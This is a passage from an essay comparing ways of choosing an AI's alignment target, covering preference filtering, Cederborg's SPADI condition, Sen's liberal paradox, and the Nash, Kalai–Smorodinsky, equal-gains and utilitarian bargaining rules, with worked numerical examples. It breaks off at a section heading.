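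Even a very broad filter can leave the set of improvements empty. Cederborg imagines an AI that ignores every preference about itself or any human being, as well as any that are dangerous, spiteful or hard to satisfy. Intef and Ahmose, who want different temples rebuilt from the same stones, can still block every improvement. In the baseline, this AI never acts, and a misaligned AI eventually destroys the stones and kills everyone. Both men would regard the loss of the stones as an accident, and each prefers an accident to a world in which an AI could have rebuilt the right temple and didn't. Since the AI can rebuild only one temple, at least one of them prefers the baseline whatever it does. The case is contrived, but it shows that a designer cannot guarantee an improvement by listing the kinds of preference to ignore.

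The philosopher Robert Goodin defended filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued that if we count people's preferences because we respect people, we have no reason to count a preference that shows contempt for them. He also pointed out that people launder their own preferences, since those choosing for a whole society often set aside wishes they would be ashamed to defend in public.

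This works for a man who is ashamed of his malice, but Bob is proud of his view and calls it justice. A widow who wants her husband's murderer in prison also wants someone to be worse off, and most people would hesitate to call her antisocial. Harsanyi's list includes envy, but a poor man's complaint about his neighbour's wealth might be envy or a claim of fairness. Somebody has to make these judgements before the bargaining starts, but bargaining was attractive because it seemed to let people cooperate without first agreeing about morality. A short list of excluded motives requires much less agreement than a complete moral theory, but people like Bob will reject even a short list.

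The filter also gives people a reason to disguise their motives, whereas Dalrymple wanted stakeholders to work together without hiding their goals. Dworkin recognised that even honest people's motives are hard to separate. A white applicant to a law school who wants white classmates has a preference about his own surroundings, but that preference depends on his contempt for others. Dworkin concluded that a democracy cannot filter votes in practice and should instead give people rights against the decisions that external preferences are most likely to produce. An AI that could read motives accurately would remove the practical difficulty, but designers would still have to tell it which motives to exclude.

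### Measuring well-being instead

A designer could measure how well people's lives go instead of sorting their preferences. Bob would be healthier, be richer and live longer under a merciful AI, so he gains by most measures of well-being, however much he disapproves.

Many philosophers think that well-being is a better standard than preference for judging people's claims on others. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) that a man willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god does not therefore have as strong a claim to help with the monument as to help with food. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined meeting a stranger who is ill and hoping that she recovers. If she recovers and he never hears of it, his wish has come true but his life has not gone any better. On this view, even kind wishes about other people often have little to do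 with the well-being of the person who holds them.

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* adds a well-being test to the test of people's own values, so an outcome must pass both. The well-being test therefore cannot help when no outcome passes the values test. To solve the problem of Bob, it would have to replace the values test.

Replacing preferences with well-being would let whoever defines well-being override what people want. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion would gain from a forced one by any measure based on health. If the measure is happiness, an AI could comfort someone who wants heretics punished by falsely telling him that it had punished them, and this would count as an improvement. A measure that also includes knowledge and freedom would avoid this, but people would have to agree on how much weight each gets. They may find that easier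 than agreeing on whether to punish heretics, because almost everyone wants to be healthy and safe. A minimum standard that covers only health and safety is much easier to defend than a complete theory of the good life.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's remedy is a condition he calls Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). An alignment target meets it if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts.

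His modified version of Parliamentary CEV shows how the condition could work. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if at least one of these is true:

- The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule applies to everyone. In Yudkowsky's example, the hostile 1% could no longer choose hell for other people if they won the lottery, so nobody would make concessions to avoid it. A hostile winner could still choose to take all the world's resources and leave everyone else with nothing, because the rule allows preferences about oneself. Cederborg says the condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

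He also suggests applying it to the Pareto test. The test amounts to trillions of demands, many made by one person about another. The AI could let Steve decide what happens to the demands that refer only to him, instead of trying to satisfy them all.

An AI with this feature no longer does what a group wants. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that everyone except Dave would like Dave to stop being someone who enjoys cracking his knuckles. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that this is what the group wants, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI with this feature would still leave him alone. Cederborg doesn't consider this a loss, because doing what a group wants can be as bad for its members as doing what a person wants can be for that person's cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer, an AI that does what he wants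 may kill every one of his cells, and nobody would conclude that it had misunderstood him.

The next table shows how the three ways of excluding preferences would treat some of the wishes in these examples.

| Wish | Exclude all external preferences | Exclude only hostile ones | Modified PCEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa wants Leo to be healthy | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| Bob wants heretics to suffer | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
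| People want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles | Ignored | Counted | Ignored unless Dave approves |
| Bob wants no AI that spares heretics | Unclear | Probably counted | Unclear |
| Intef wants the older temple rebuilt | Probably counted | Counted | Counted |

The fourth row is a serious problem for Cederborg's remedy. He says his condition would fix Dalrymple's proposal, but it helps only if Bob's objection to an AI that spares heretics counts as a preference about the heretics. On its face, the objection is about the AI, and Cederborg makes the same point against the commenter's filter. In the last row, Intef's wish isn't about anyone, so he and Ahmose could still rule out every improvement.

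Cederborg admits in his comments on *A list of core AI safety problems* that the condition is "obviously very underspecified" and that the classification of many borderline cases will be arbitrary. He thinks it is still useful because some proposals clearly fail it and designers can reject those. This is a fair defence of the condition as a test for bad targets, but it helps less with building the modified parliament, where the AI would have to classify every borderline case. If Dave plays the drums at night, his neighbour might wish that Dave would stop, which is a preference about Dave, or that her bedroom were quiet, which is a preference about herself. The AI would satisfy either wish by silencing the drums.

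The exception for well-being is also open to abuse. An inquisitor who believes that pain will save Steve's soul would say he is concerned for Steve's well-being. The designers need to specify whose idea of well-being the rule uses. If they use Steve's, the exception allows little beyond what he would approve of anyway, and if they use their own, they face the same disagreements as under a well-being test.

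### Settling for less than unanimity

Economists have long known that requiring unanimity gives power to people who hold out. In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments approve taxes by near-unanimity, because full unanimity would let a single member block a plan that benefited almost everyone. Dalrymple's phrase "as close as possible" allows a similar compromise. One way to apply it is to choose the outcome that leaves the fewest people below the baseline. Counting people avoids comparing the sizes of their losses, but it treats someone who is slightly annoyed the same as someone who is tortured.

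A supermajority rule has the same weakness. If one person in a million objects as Bob does, the AI can act only if the rule lets it ignore at least one person in a million. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. The rule doesn't require these to be the 8,000 who object to mercy. The AI could satisfy Bob by punishing 8,000 heretics, or take everything that 8,000 rich people own and share it among everyone else.

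Designers could combine a supermajority with a minimum level of well-being. An outcome would pass if nearly everyone preferred it to the baseline and it left nobody less healthy, safe or free. Bob would lose his veto but keep his home and his health, and the AI could not sacrifice the heretics to please him. The combination would still fail people whose deepest commitments are unusual. An AI might rebuild the world in a way that a small sect considers blasphemous, and the sect could not block the change as long as its members' well-being did not fall below the minimum.

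Another way to relax unanimity is to include fewer people, but Cederborg expects those who can only just be bribed to dominate any such group. To see why, suppose that two people divide 100 points' worth of concessions. One breaks even with no concessions, and the other is so offended by the AI that he needs 90 to break even. If the Nash bargaining solution divides the concessions, it maximises

x × (100 − x − 90)

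where x is the first person's share. The result is x = 5, so the offended man gets 95. Had he needed 50, he would have got 75, and had he needed more than 100, no deal would have been possible. If designers leave out only the people who cannot be bribed, those who remain include the ones with the most expensive demands.

If designers leave people out at random, or include only one delegate per country, there is no particular reason for the group to consist of people who can only just be bribed. But there would be no guarantee that an improvement exists, and everyone outside the group would lose the protection that the Pareto test was supposed to give.

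### Relying on reflection

Designers could also count everyone's preferences in full and rely on reflection to remove hatred that rests on mistakes. A hateful person would then give up such hatred himself, without anyone imposing a moral judgement on him, and would presumably still love his family. Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that the idea of a moral reason presupposes that fully rational people would converge in what they want.

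Other philosophers think nothing guarantees that reflection would remove antisocial preferences. Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), discusses an imaginary Caligula whose highest aim is to make others suffer. He has all the facts, and none of his values conflict. Street argues that he makes no mistake by his own standards. Harsanyi seems not to have relied on reflection either, since he counted people's "true" preferences, those they would have if they were fully informed and reasoned carefully, and still excluded the antisocial ones.

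Cederborg argues that Bob's view combines ordinary convictions. Many people believe that someone in a particular position, such as a firefighter at a burning house, can have a duty to act. If Allan sees a terrible crime and could safely call the police but doesn't, people may think badly of him however kind he is otherwise. Many also believe that the wicked deserve punishment, and many care who holds power, and not only because of the results. To eliminate Bob's view, reflection would have to remove at least one of these convictions from everyone who combines them as he does. Cederborg would rather extrapolate Bob honestly and then give Dave a say over any wishes Bob has about him.

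Relying on reflection also creates a practical problem, because the project needs governments' support before anyone has reflected. A minister who is told that he will stop minding the outcome once he is wiser still minds it today and can refuse to sign. This matters less if the hostile people have no say over whether the project goes ahead, but then the people who build the AI would be deciding whose present objections to ignore.

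### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even a very small private sphere for each person can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example has two men, a prude and a libertine, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the libertine to it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. In the table, 3 is each man's favourite outcome and 1 is his least favourite.

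| Outcome | Prude | Libertine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 3 | 1 |
| The prude reads it | 2 | 3 |
| The libertine reads it | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that each man may decide whether he himself reads the book when the other isn't reading it.

1. The prude prefers that nobody read it to reading it himself, so "nobody" beats "prude".
2. The libertine prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so "libertine" beats "nobody".
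3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so by the Pareto principle "prude" beats "libertine".

Every outcome loses to another one, so there is no best choice. Sen's theorem says that this problem is general. No method of ranking outcomes can do all of the following and always identify a best outcome:

- It works whatever people's preferences are.
- It ranks x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y.
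- It lets at least two people each settle the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes.

The proof needs only four outcomes when the two pairs don't overlap. Suppose the first person decides the ranking of x and y, and the second decides that of z and w. The first person's order, from best to worst, is w, x, y, z, and the second person's is y, z, w, x. The first person puts x above y, the second puts z above w, and both prefer w to x and y to z. The resulting ranking is therefore circular: x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x.

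The book example has the same structure as the earlier case of two hostile people who could agree only on outcomes that made both their lives worse. Each man loses 1 point if he doesn't get his way about his own reading and 2 points if the other man gets his way about his, so h is 2 for both and the product is 4. If the libertine is going to read the book, the AI can make both men "better off" by taking it away from him and giving it to the prude. Neither man then does what he wants, but each is pleased that the other is frustrated.

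### Replies to Sen

The economist Julian Blau, in *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), blamed the conflict on meddlesome preferences. In the example, each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If either cared less about the other's reading than about his own, the circle would disappear. This explains when the problem arises, but an AI that serves billions of people cannot assume nobody is meddlesome.

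*A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (Gibbard, 1974) lets people waive their rights. If the prude insists on not reading the book, the libertine will read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least, so the prude would do better to waive his right and read it himself. Sen objected that such a deal would be hard to enforce without intruding on private life, because somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading. A superintelligence could check easily, but the intrusion would be just as objectionable.

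Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that rights should be used to rank outcomes. In his view, people exercise their rights first, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. The libertine then reads the book, although both men would have preferred the prude to read it. Sen instead weakened the Pareto principle in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976). He thought that the reasons behind a unanimous preference matter, and that someone who respects other people's rights may not want his meddlesome preferences to count. If even one person takes that attitude, the conflict can be resolved.

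Cederborg's condition comes closest to Sen's own answer. Cederborg says it creates no contradictions because it gives people influence in "AI preference adoption space" instead of over outcomes. This is correct for the book example. If neither man approves of the other's wish about what he reads, the AI disregards both wishes. The prude doesn't want to read the book and the libertine does, so the libertine reads it. The AI has avoided the circle by choosing an outcome that both men, with all their wishes counted, consider worse than another available outcome. Dalrymple asked for improvements as judged by people's own values, but an AI with Cederborg's condition can guarantee improvements only as judged by the part of each person's values that other people have not vetoed.

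That loss seems worth accepting to protect heretics, but how often it occurs depends on the details of the rule. If the two men could make their approval conditional on each other's, they could strike Gibbard's bargain and have the prude read the book. But rich people could then also buy poor people's approval for treatment that the rule was meant to prevent. The prude might also sincerely want to protect a gullible man from a corrupting book, while the libertine might sincerely think that it would do the prude good. Both wishes would then count as concern for the other's well-being, and the AI could give the book to the prude, who doesn't want to read it.

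## Choosing one outcome among the improvements

Even after designers decide which preferences count, many outcomes may leave everyone better off, so the AI needs a rule for choosing one. An invented example helps compare the main rules. An AI can add 90 units of resources to what Ann and Ben would have without a superintelligence. Each unit is worth one point to whoever uses it. Ann can use any amount, but Ben has modest wishes and can use at most 30. If a and b are their gains over this baseline, the AI can achieve any a and b with a + b ≤ 90 and b ≤ 30.

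### Four rules

As before, uᵢ is party i's utility from an outcome and dᵢ is that party's baseline. Each rule chooses among the outcomes that leave no party below its baseline.

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most that party could gain, and makes this fraction as large as possible. If mᵢ is the highest utility that party i gets from any improvement, the fraction is (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(mᵢ − dᵢ).
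- The equal-gains solution makes uᵢ − dᵢ the same for everyone and as large as possible.
- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, u₁ + … + uₙ.

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) describe the sum as the most commonly accepted method across the social sciences, philosophy and AI development.

| Rule | Ann gains | Ben gains | Units unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 | 30 | 0 |
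| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Utilitarian sum | 60 to 90 | 0 to 30 | 0 |

If the AI hands out all 90 units, the product a × b is largest when the two gains are as close as possible. Ben can gain at most 30, so he gets 30 and Ann gets 60. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain, which is 90 for Ann and 30 for Ben. Both get 75% of their maximum, so Ann gets three times as much as Ben.

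The equal-gains rule leaves 30 units unused, because Ben has no use for them and giving them to Ann would make the gains unequal. A common fix is to let the AI hand out whatever remains as long as nobody loses by it, which here gives Ann 60 and Ben 30, the same as the Nash solution. The sum is 90 however the AI divides the units, so the utilitarian rule rates giving Ann everything and giving Ben all he can use as equally good.

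### The conditions behind the rules

John Nash proved in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists:

- Pareto optimality: no other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's position, all parties gain equally.
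- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of someone's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule would not have chosen doesn't change its choice.

The proof turns the problem into a symmetric one. For Ann and Ben it takes three steps.

1. Count each unit that Ben uses as two points. By scale invariance this makes no difference to the outcome. In points, 60 units for Ann and 30 for Ben is now (60, 60).
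2. Imagine that the AI could divide 120 points in any way at all. These imaginary options include everything it can really do, since a + 2b is never more than 120. The imaginary problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require (60, 60).
3. Take the imaginary options away again. Because (60, 60) is still available, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the AI to keep choosing it.

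Anyone who dislikes the result will probably object to the last step. Ann and Ben are in the same position in the imaginary problem, but in the real one Ben gets everything he could use while Ann gets two-thirds of her maximum. The condition treats that difference as irrelevant.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this condition with a form of monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let one party get more at every level of the other's utility, and the other's maximum stays the same, the first party should not end up with less. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, among two-party rules that meet the remaining conditions, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

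Nash's rule violates monotonicity in a variant of the example. Suppose the AI is at first bad at helping Ben, so that each unit it gives him beyond 20 reduces Ann's gain by seven. The Nash solution is then 70 for Ann and 20 for Ben. If the AI improves until each unit for Ben reduces Ann's gain by at most one, the solution becomes 60 for Ann and 30 for Ben. Ann loses 10 only because the technology improved, even though the most each could gain is still 90 for Ann and 30 for Ben. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same improvement raises Ann's gain from 63 to 67.5 and Ben's from 21 to 22.5.

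However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lets options nobody would choose affect the outcome. If the AI lost the ability to give Ann more than 67.5 units, the original outcome of 67.5 and 22.5 would still be available, but the rule would choose about 62.3 and 27.7 instead. This is a considerable drawback when the options include anything a superintelligence could do. Each person's share would depend on the best future the AI could create for that person alone, which is difficult to estimate and nobody intends to bring about.

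The equal gains rule drops scale invariance instead, but it ensures that no party loses when the set of options grows. Suppose Ben learns to use up to 60 units. Ann's gain falls from 60 to 45 under Nash's rule and from 67.5 to 54 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so under either rule she has a reason to oppose his learning this. Under equal gains, her gain rises from 30 to 45. Kalai showed in 1977 that any rule that has this property and meets some milder conditions must divide gains in fixed proportions. Equal gains is the case in which the proportions are the same for everyone.

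The utilitarian sum also lacks scale invariance, and it does not depend on the baseline. In the example, the baseline affects the utilitarian outcome only because the AI may not push anyone below it.

Another argument for Nash's rule doesn't depend on these conditions. When two parties take turns making offers, the more patient one does better. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that as both become very patient, the first mover's advantage disappears and the split approaches Nash's. So a planner who wants to copy the deal that equally patient people would reach by themselves has a reason to use Nash's rule. The argument is weaker for a planner who wants a fair deal, since it isn't obvious that patience deserves a reward.

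### Why sums and equal gains need a common scale

Ben's utility function has no natural scale, and the next table shows how many units he and Ann would receive on four different ones.

| Points for each unit Ben uses | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 and 30 | 67.5 and 22.5 | 15 and 30 | 90 and 0 |
| 1 | 60 and 30 | 67.5 and 22.5 | 30 and 30 | any full division |
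| 2 | 60 and 30 | 67.5 and 22.5 | 60 and 30 | 60 and 30 |
| 100 | 60 and 30 | 67.5 and 22.5 | 89.1 and 0.9 | 60 and 30 |

Measuring Ben's utility on a higher scale helps him when the rule maximizes the sum of utilities, because his satisfaction counts for more. But it hurts him under a rule that equalizes gains, since a tiny amount of resources already gives him as many points as Ann.

Designers cannot avoid weights by finding a cleverer formula. A theorem that goes back to Harsanyi shows that if a compromise is itself a utility function, and ranks one option at least as high as another whenever everyone does, then it maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses the theorem to study cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, and notes that it leaves the weights open. He also proves that agents who act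 separately generally have to use the same weights if they are to waste nothing. Suppose that one AI gives Ann and Ben equal weight and a second AI gives Ben triple weight. The second AI may be taking 3 points from Ann to give Ben 1, while the first could give Ben that point by taking only 1 from Ann. If the first AI gave Ben the point instead, Ann would gain 2 points and Ben would lose nothing.

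One way to set the weights is to normalise the utility functions, for example by rescaling them to have the same variance across the options. Treutlein rejects this because it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal. In his example, two players each choose between two actions, giving four outcomes.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both act for themselves | 0 | 0 |
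| Only player 1 changes course | −1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 changes course | −3 | −1 |
| Both change course | −4 | 2 |

The two players' scores already have the same variance, so normalising does not change their relative weights. The outcome with the highest sum, −1 + 3 = 2, is worse for player 1 than the first outcome. No outcome in the table is better than the first for both players, so a bargaining rule with the first outcome as its baseline would have kept them there.

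Equal variance fails much more badly when there are very many options, because the influence of a person who cares about exactly one future grows with the square root of the number of options. Such a person, as in Cederborg's example, could outvote all of humanity. With 100 options he has the votes of about five ordinary people, which a committee could tolerate, but with more than about 3 × 10²⁰ options he outvotes eight billion people.

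*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* explains why an ordinary person's scores are so much more even. If Steve's favourite world is one in which many people lead pleasant lives, small changes to those people and their circumstances produce a huge number of worlds that he would like almost as much. The single-minded person likes no other world almost as much as their favourite. Two other normalisations, which use different measures of spread, have the same flaw.

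Another method sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. This limits the single-minded person's influence, because no two options can differ by more than 1, but it also gives little influence to people who face a terrible threat. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the difference between heaven and nothing is only 1/101 of a potential victim's scale. A person with nothing to fear would have up to 101 times as much influence over any choice that didn't involve hell.

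### When utilitarians and egalitarians agree

Two points per unit is the only scale for Ben in the table on which the utilitarian sum and equal gains both choose 60 and 30 units, the Nash solution. This is an instance of a result that Harsanyi published in 1959, and on which de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, builds. An outcome in which everyone gains is the Nash solution exactly when there are positive weights λᵢ for which

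- no available outcome has a larger weighted sum λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ, and
- the weighted gain λᵢ(uᵢ − dᵢ) is the same for every party.

If Ann gains 60 and Ben gains 30, weights of 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben make their weighted gains equal at 60, and the total of 120 is the largest possible with those weights. No weights meet both conditions for the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, where Ann gains 67.5 and Ben gains 22.5. Ben would need a weight of 3 to make the weighted gains equal, but with that weight the total is only 135, compared with 150 for the outcome with gains of 60 and 30.

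The reasoning is short enough to follow without much mathematics.

1. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. If we rescale someone's utility, the logarithm changes by a constant, so the best outcome stays the same.
2. We can therefore choose scales on which everyone gains exactly 1 point at the Nash solution.
3. Close to a gain of 1, the logarithm rises at the same rate as the gain itself.
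4. If some other outcome had a higher total gain, the AI could give it a tiny probability. This would raise the total, and so it would also raise the sum of the logarithms. But the Nash solution already maximises that sum, so no such outcome exists.
5. Nobody can then gain without somebody losing, and everyone gains the same amount, so an egalitarian also chooses the Nash solution.

The argument should appeal to someone behind a veil of ignorance, who has to choose a division without knowing whether they will be Ann or Ben. A utilitarian would maximise the expected gain, and an egalitarian would maximise the worst case. Both first have to compare Ann's points with Ben's, and Nash's rule gives them a scale on which they can choose the same division.

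But the scale is calculated from the outcome, so it cannot justify the outcome. Ben's weight is 2 because he gains half as many units as Ann, not because anyone has found that resources matter twice as much to him. If he could use all 90 units, his weight would be 1. An egalitarian with independent evidence about how much Ben benefits from a unit has no reason to use this weight instead. The result is most useful to designers without such evidence.

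### A Nash bargain from a lottery

Dalrymple's proposal in *A list of core AI safety problems* measures gains from a lottery. He later clarified that the winner may choose any improvement on a world without superintelligence. If Ann wins, she takes all 90 units. If Ben wins, he takes the 30 he can use and may leave the other 60 to Ann. The lottery then gives Ann 75 units and Ben 15 on average. Since all 90 units are in use, helping one of them would hurt the other, so a Nash bargain from this baseline changes nothing. Ben's 15 units are half of what he would get if the AI applied Nash's rule directly to the no-superintelligence baseline.

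Ben loses because he is easy to please. His favourite outcome leaves Ann plenty, but hers leaves him nothing, so the lottery is good for Ann and she has little to gain from a deal. The result also depends on what Ben would do with resources that make no difference to him.

| If Ben wins, the 60 spare units | Average result of the lottery | Nash bargain from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| All go to Ann | 75 and 15 | 75 and 15 |
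| Half go to Ann | 60 and 15 | 67.5 and 22.5 |
| Go to waste | 45 and 15 | 60 and 30 |

Ben doubles his gain if he would let the spare units go to waste as the winner. Someone who knew the rule might adopt that attitude on purpose, which would be a threat. Designers could prevent this by requiring the winner to choose a Pareto-optimal improvement, but that requirement forces the outcome in the first row, the worst one for Ben.

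Economists had connected Nash's rule to such lotteries long before Dalrymple. A rule satisfies midpoint domination if every party does at least as well as it would in a lottery that picks one party at random to be Dalrymple's restricted dictator, who can choose any outcome that keeps the others at or above the baseline. Hervé Moulin proved in *Le choix social utilitariste* (1983) that Nash's rule is the only one that always selects a single outcome, satisfies midpoint domination and is independent of irrelevant alternatives.

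Under Nash's rule with the no-superintelligence baseline, everyone therefore usually does at least as well as they would under the lottery, even if designers don't add the lottery as a second baseline. Adding it can still change who gets what.

Ann and Ben's case is an exception, since a direct Nash bargain gives Ann 60 and the lottery can give her 75. De Clippel rules out such cases by assuming that some utility can always be transferred from one party to another. That assumption fails here because once Ben has his 30 units, taking more from Ann doesn't help him. De Clippel's own counterexample is similar, in that Nash's rule gives (1, 1) while the lottery gives (1.5, 0.5).

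Some economists use a weaker test that doesn't depend on what a winner leaves for the others. *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution* requires only that each of n parties get at least 1/n of the most that party could have. In the example, Ann must get at least 45 and Ben at least 15. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes pass, as they do in general according to *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*. Equal gains fails because Ann gets only 30. The constrained version would choose the nearest outcome that passes, which gives Ann 45 and Ben 30 and leaves 15 units unused.

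The lottery leaves more room for a deal when extra resources are worth less and less to someone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of two people sharing a pie. One person's utility equals his share x, and the other's is √(1 − x), so she gets half of her maximum utility from a quarter of the pie. Without a deal, both get 0. The next table includes the rules in that example and adds the sum and the lottery.

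| Rule | His share | His utility | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash from no deal | 67% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Nash from the lottery | 63% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky or equal gains | 62% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Lottery for the whole pie | all or nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both people do at least as well under every deal in the table as under the lottery, but the two Nash bargains still differ. In this example, the direct bargain favours the man, whose utility keeps rising at the same rate. Dalrymple's second baseline helps the woman, who is easier to satisfy, but it hurt Ben, who was too. Designers would therefore have to calculate its effect on easily satisfied people for each problem.

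### Carrying out a bargain in stages

De Clippel's own theorem replaces Moulin's independence condition with one about the baseline. If the parties agree on an outcome and the baseline then moves part of the way towards it, the new condition requires them to reach the same agreement when they bargain again. Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies both this condition and midpoint domination, under some technical assumptions about the options.

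The condition matters for a plan like Dalrymple's, in which a shutdown timer lets people change course at regular intervals. If the AI has delivered half of Ann and Ben's Nash bargain, they have 30 and 15. A new Nash bargain from that point again leads to 60 and 30, so neither gains by asking for one. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, half of the bargain is 33.75 and 11.25, and a new bargain from there leads to about 65.5 and 24.5. The original bargain would have led to 67.5 and 22.5, so Ben would want to renegotiate and Ann would want to stop him.

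Another method, which de Clippel attributes to Howard Raiffa, repeats the lottery. The parties treat its average result as a partial agreement, use it as the baseline for a second lottery, and continue until nothing remains to divide. If Ben wastes what he cannot use, Ann and Ben average 45 and 15 after the first lottery, 60 and 22.5 after the second, and 63.75 and 26.25 after the third, which is the last.

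### From two parties to billions

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes often differ modestly when there are only two parties, but the difference can be very large when one person disagrees with everyone else. Suppose n − 1 people share a favourite future and the last person has a different one. Each future gives its supporters 1 point and leaves the others at their baseline of 0. The AI may choose between the futures by lottery, with probability p of choosing the last person's favourite.

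If p is the chance of the loner's future and n is the population, Nash's rule maximises p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which gives p = 1/n. With eight billion people, that is one in eight billion. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum. The loner's fraction is p and everyone else's is 1 − p, so p is one half. The equal-gains rule gives the same result on this scale.

Nash's rule is far more acceptable here because its result depends on how many people want something. But this lets people gain influence by copying digital minds, so designers who choose the rule have to control who counts as a party. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't have this weakness, because a million copies of the loner wouldn't change its result, but it gives great power to any eccentric.

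The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also waste resources when there are more than two parties. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the same farm, while Carl wants a cure for his illness that takes nothing from the other two. Each has a maximum gain of 1. Ann and Ben can't both get more than half the farm, and the rule gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum gain, so Carl gets only half a cure. Nash's rule gives him the whole cure.

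If Ann accepts her half of the farm and leaves, and Ben and Carl apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to what remains, Carl now gets the whole cure. Nash's rule never changes the remaining parties' results in this way. It satisfies multilateral stability, the condition that when some parties' results are fixed and the others bargain again, the others should end up with what they already had. Treutlein finds this condition very appealing and reports a theorem by Terje Lensberg (1988) that uses it in place of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The condition would also let a small group check its part of a worldwide bargain, if the group knows what everyone outside it receives.

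Neither rule accounts for what some members of the group could achieve without the others. If two powerful states could create all 90 units between them, and a small state contributes nothing, Nash's rule gives each state 30. The powerful states could get 45 each by making a deal without the small one. Treutlein shows that Nash bargains can be unstable in this way. An AI that already enforces the bargain could hold the group together, but governments have to decide whether to join before that AI exists.

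### Nash bargaining in machine learning

Programmers already use Nash's rule to train AI models, although the parties are usually training tasks rather than people. When a model learns several tasks at once, a change that helps with one may hurt another. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each small change to the model as a bargain between the tasks. Its method, Nash-MTL, achieved the best results known at the time on several benchmarks.

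*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains that the training program can choose any change up to a certain size at each step, and that the baseline is no change. The paper applies this idea to merging the specialised parts of a single model. Suppose that two tasks depend on separate parts of a model, and the first task's error is ten times as sensitive to changes as the second's. Maximising the sum of the improvements changes the first part ten times as much as the second, while maximising their product changes both parts equally. This scale invariance is useful because one task may produce larger numbers only because of how its errors are measured. If the two tasks require exactly opposite changes, no step improves both, and the program has the same problem as an AI with no permitted actions.

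*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses a less generous baseline. In a competitive phase, the program finds an equilibrium between the objectives, where each has some level of error δᵢ. It then looks for a model with lower errors fᵢ by minimising

−log(δ₁ − f₁) − … − log(δₙ − fₙ)

which is the same as maximising the product of the improvements. The baseline resembles a forecast of a world in which all parties pursue their own interests, whereas Navon and colleagues' baseline resembles a frozen present.

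Imitating human negotiators appears to be a poor substitute for calculating the bargain. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), people fix on the first offer, fear losses and accept early deals. Models trained on CaSiNo, a standard dataset of human negotiations, achieve almost none of the available joint gains. Correcting a proposal afterwards doesn't help much if it is close to the baseline. If a model proposed gains of 1 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben, scaling both up in proportion until no further gains were available would give them about 82 and 8, far from the Nash solution of 60 and 30. The paper's method therefore steers the model towards the Nash solution while it generates a proposal.

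### Combining conflicting human feedback

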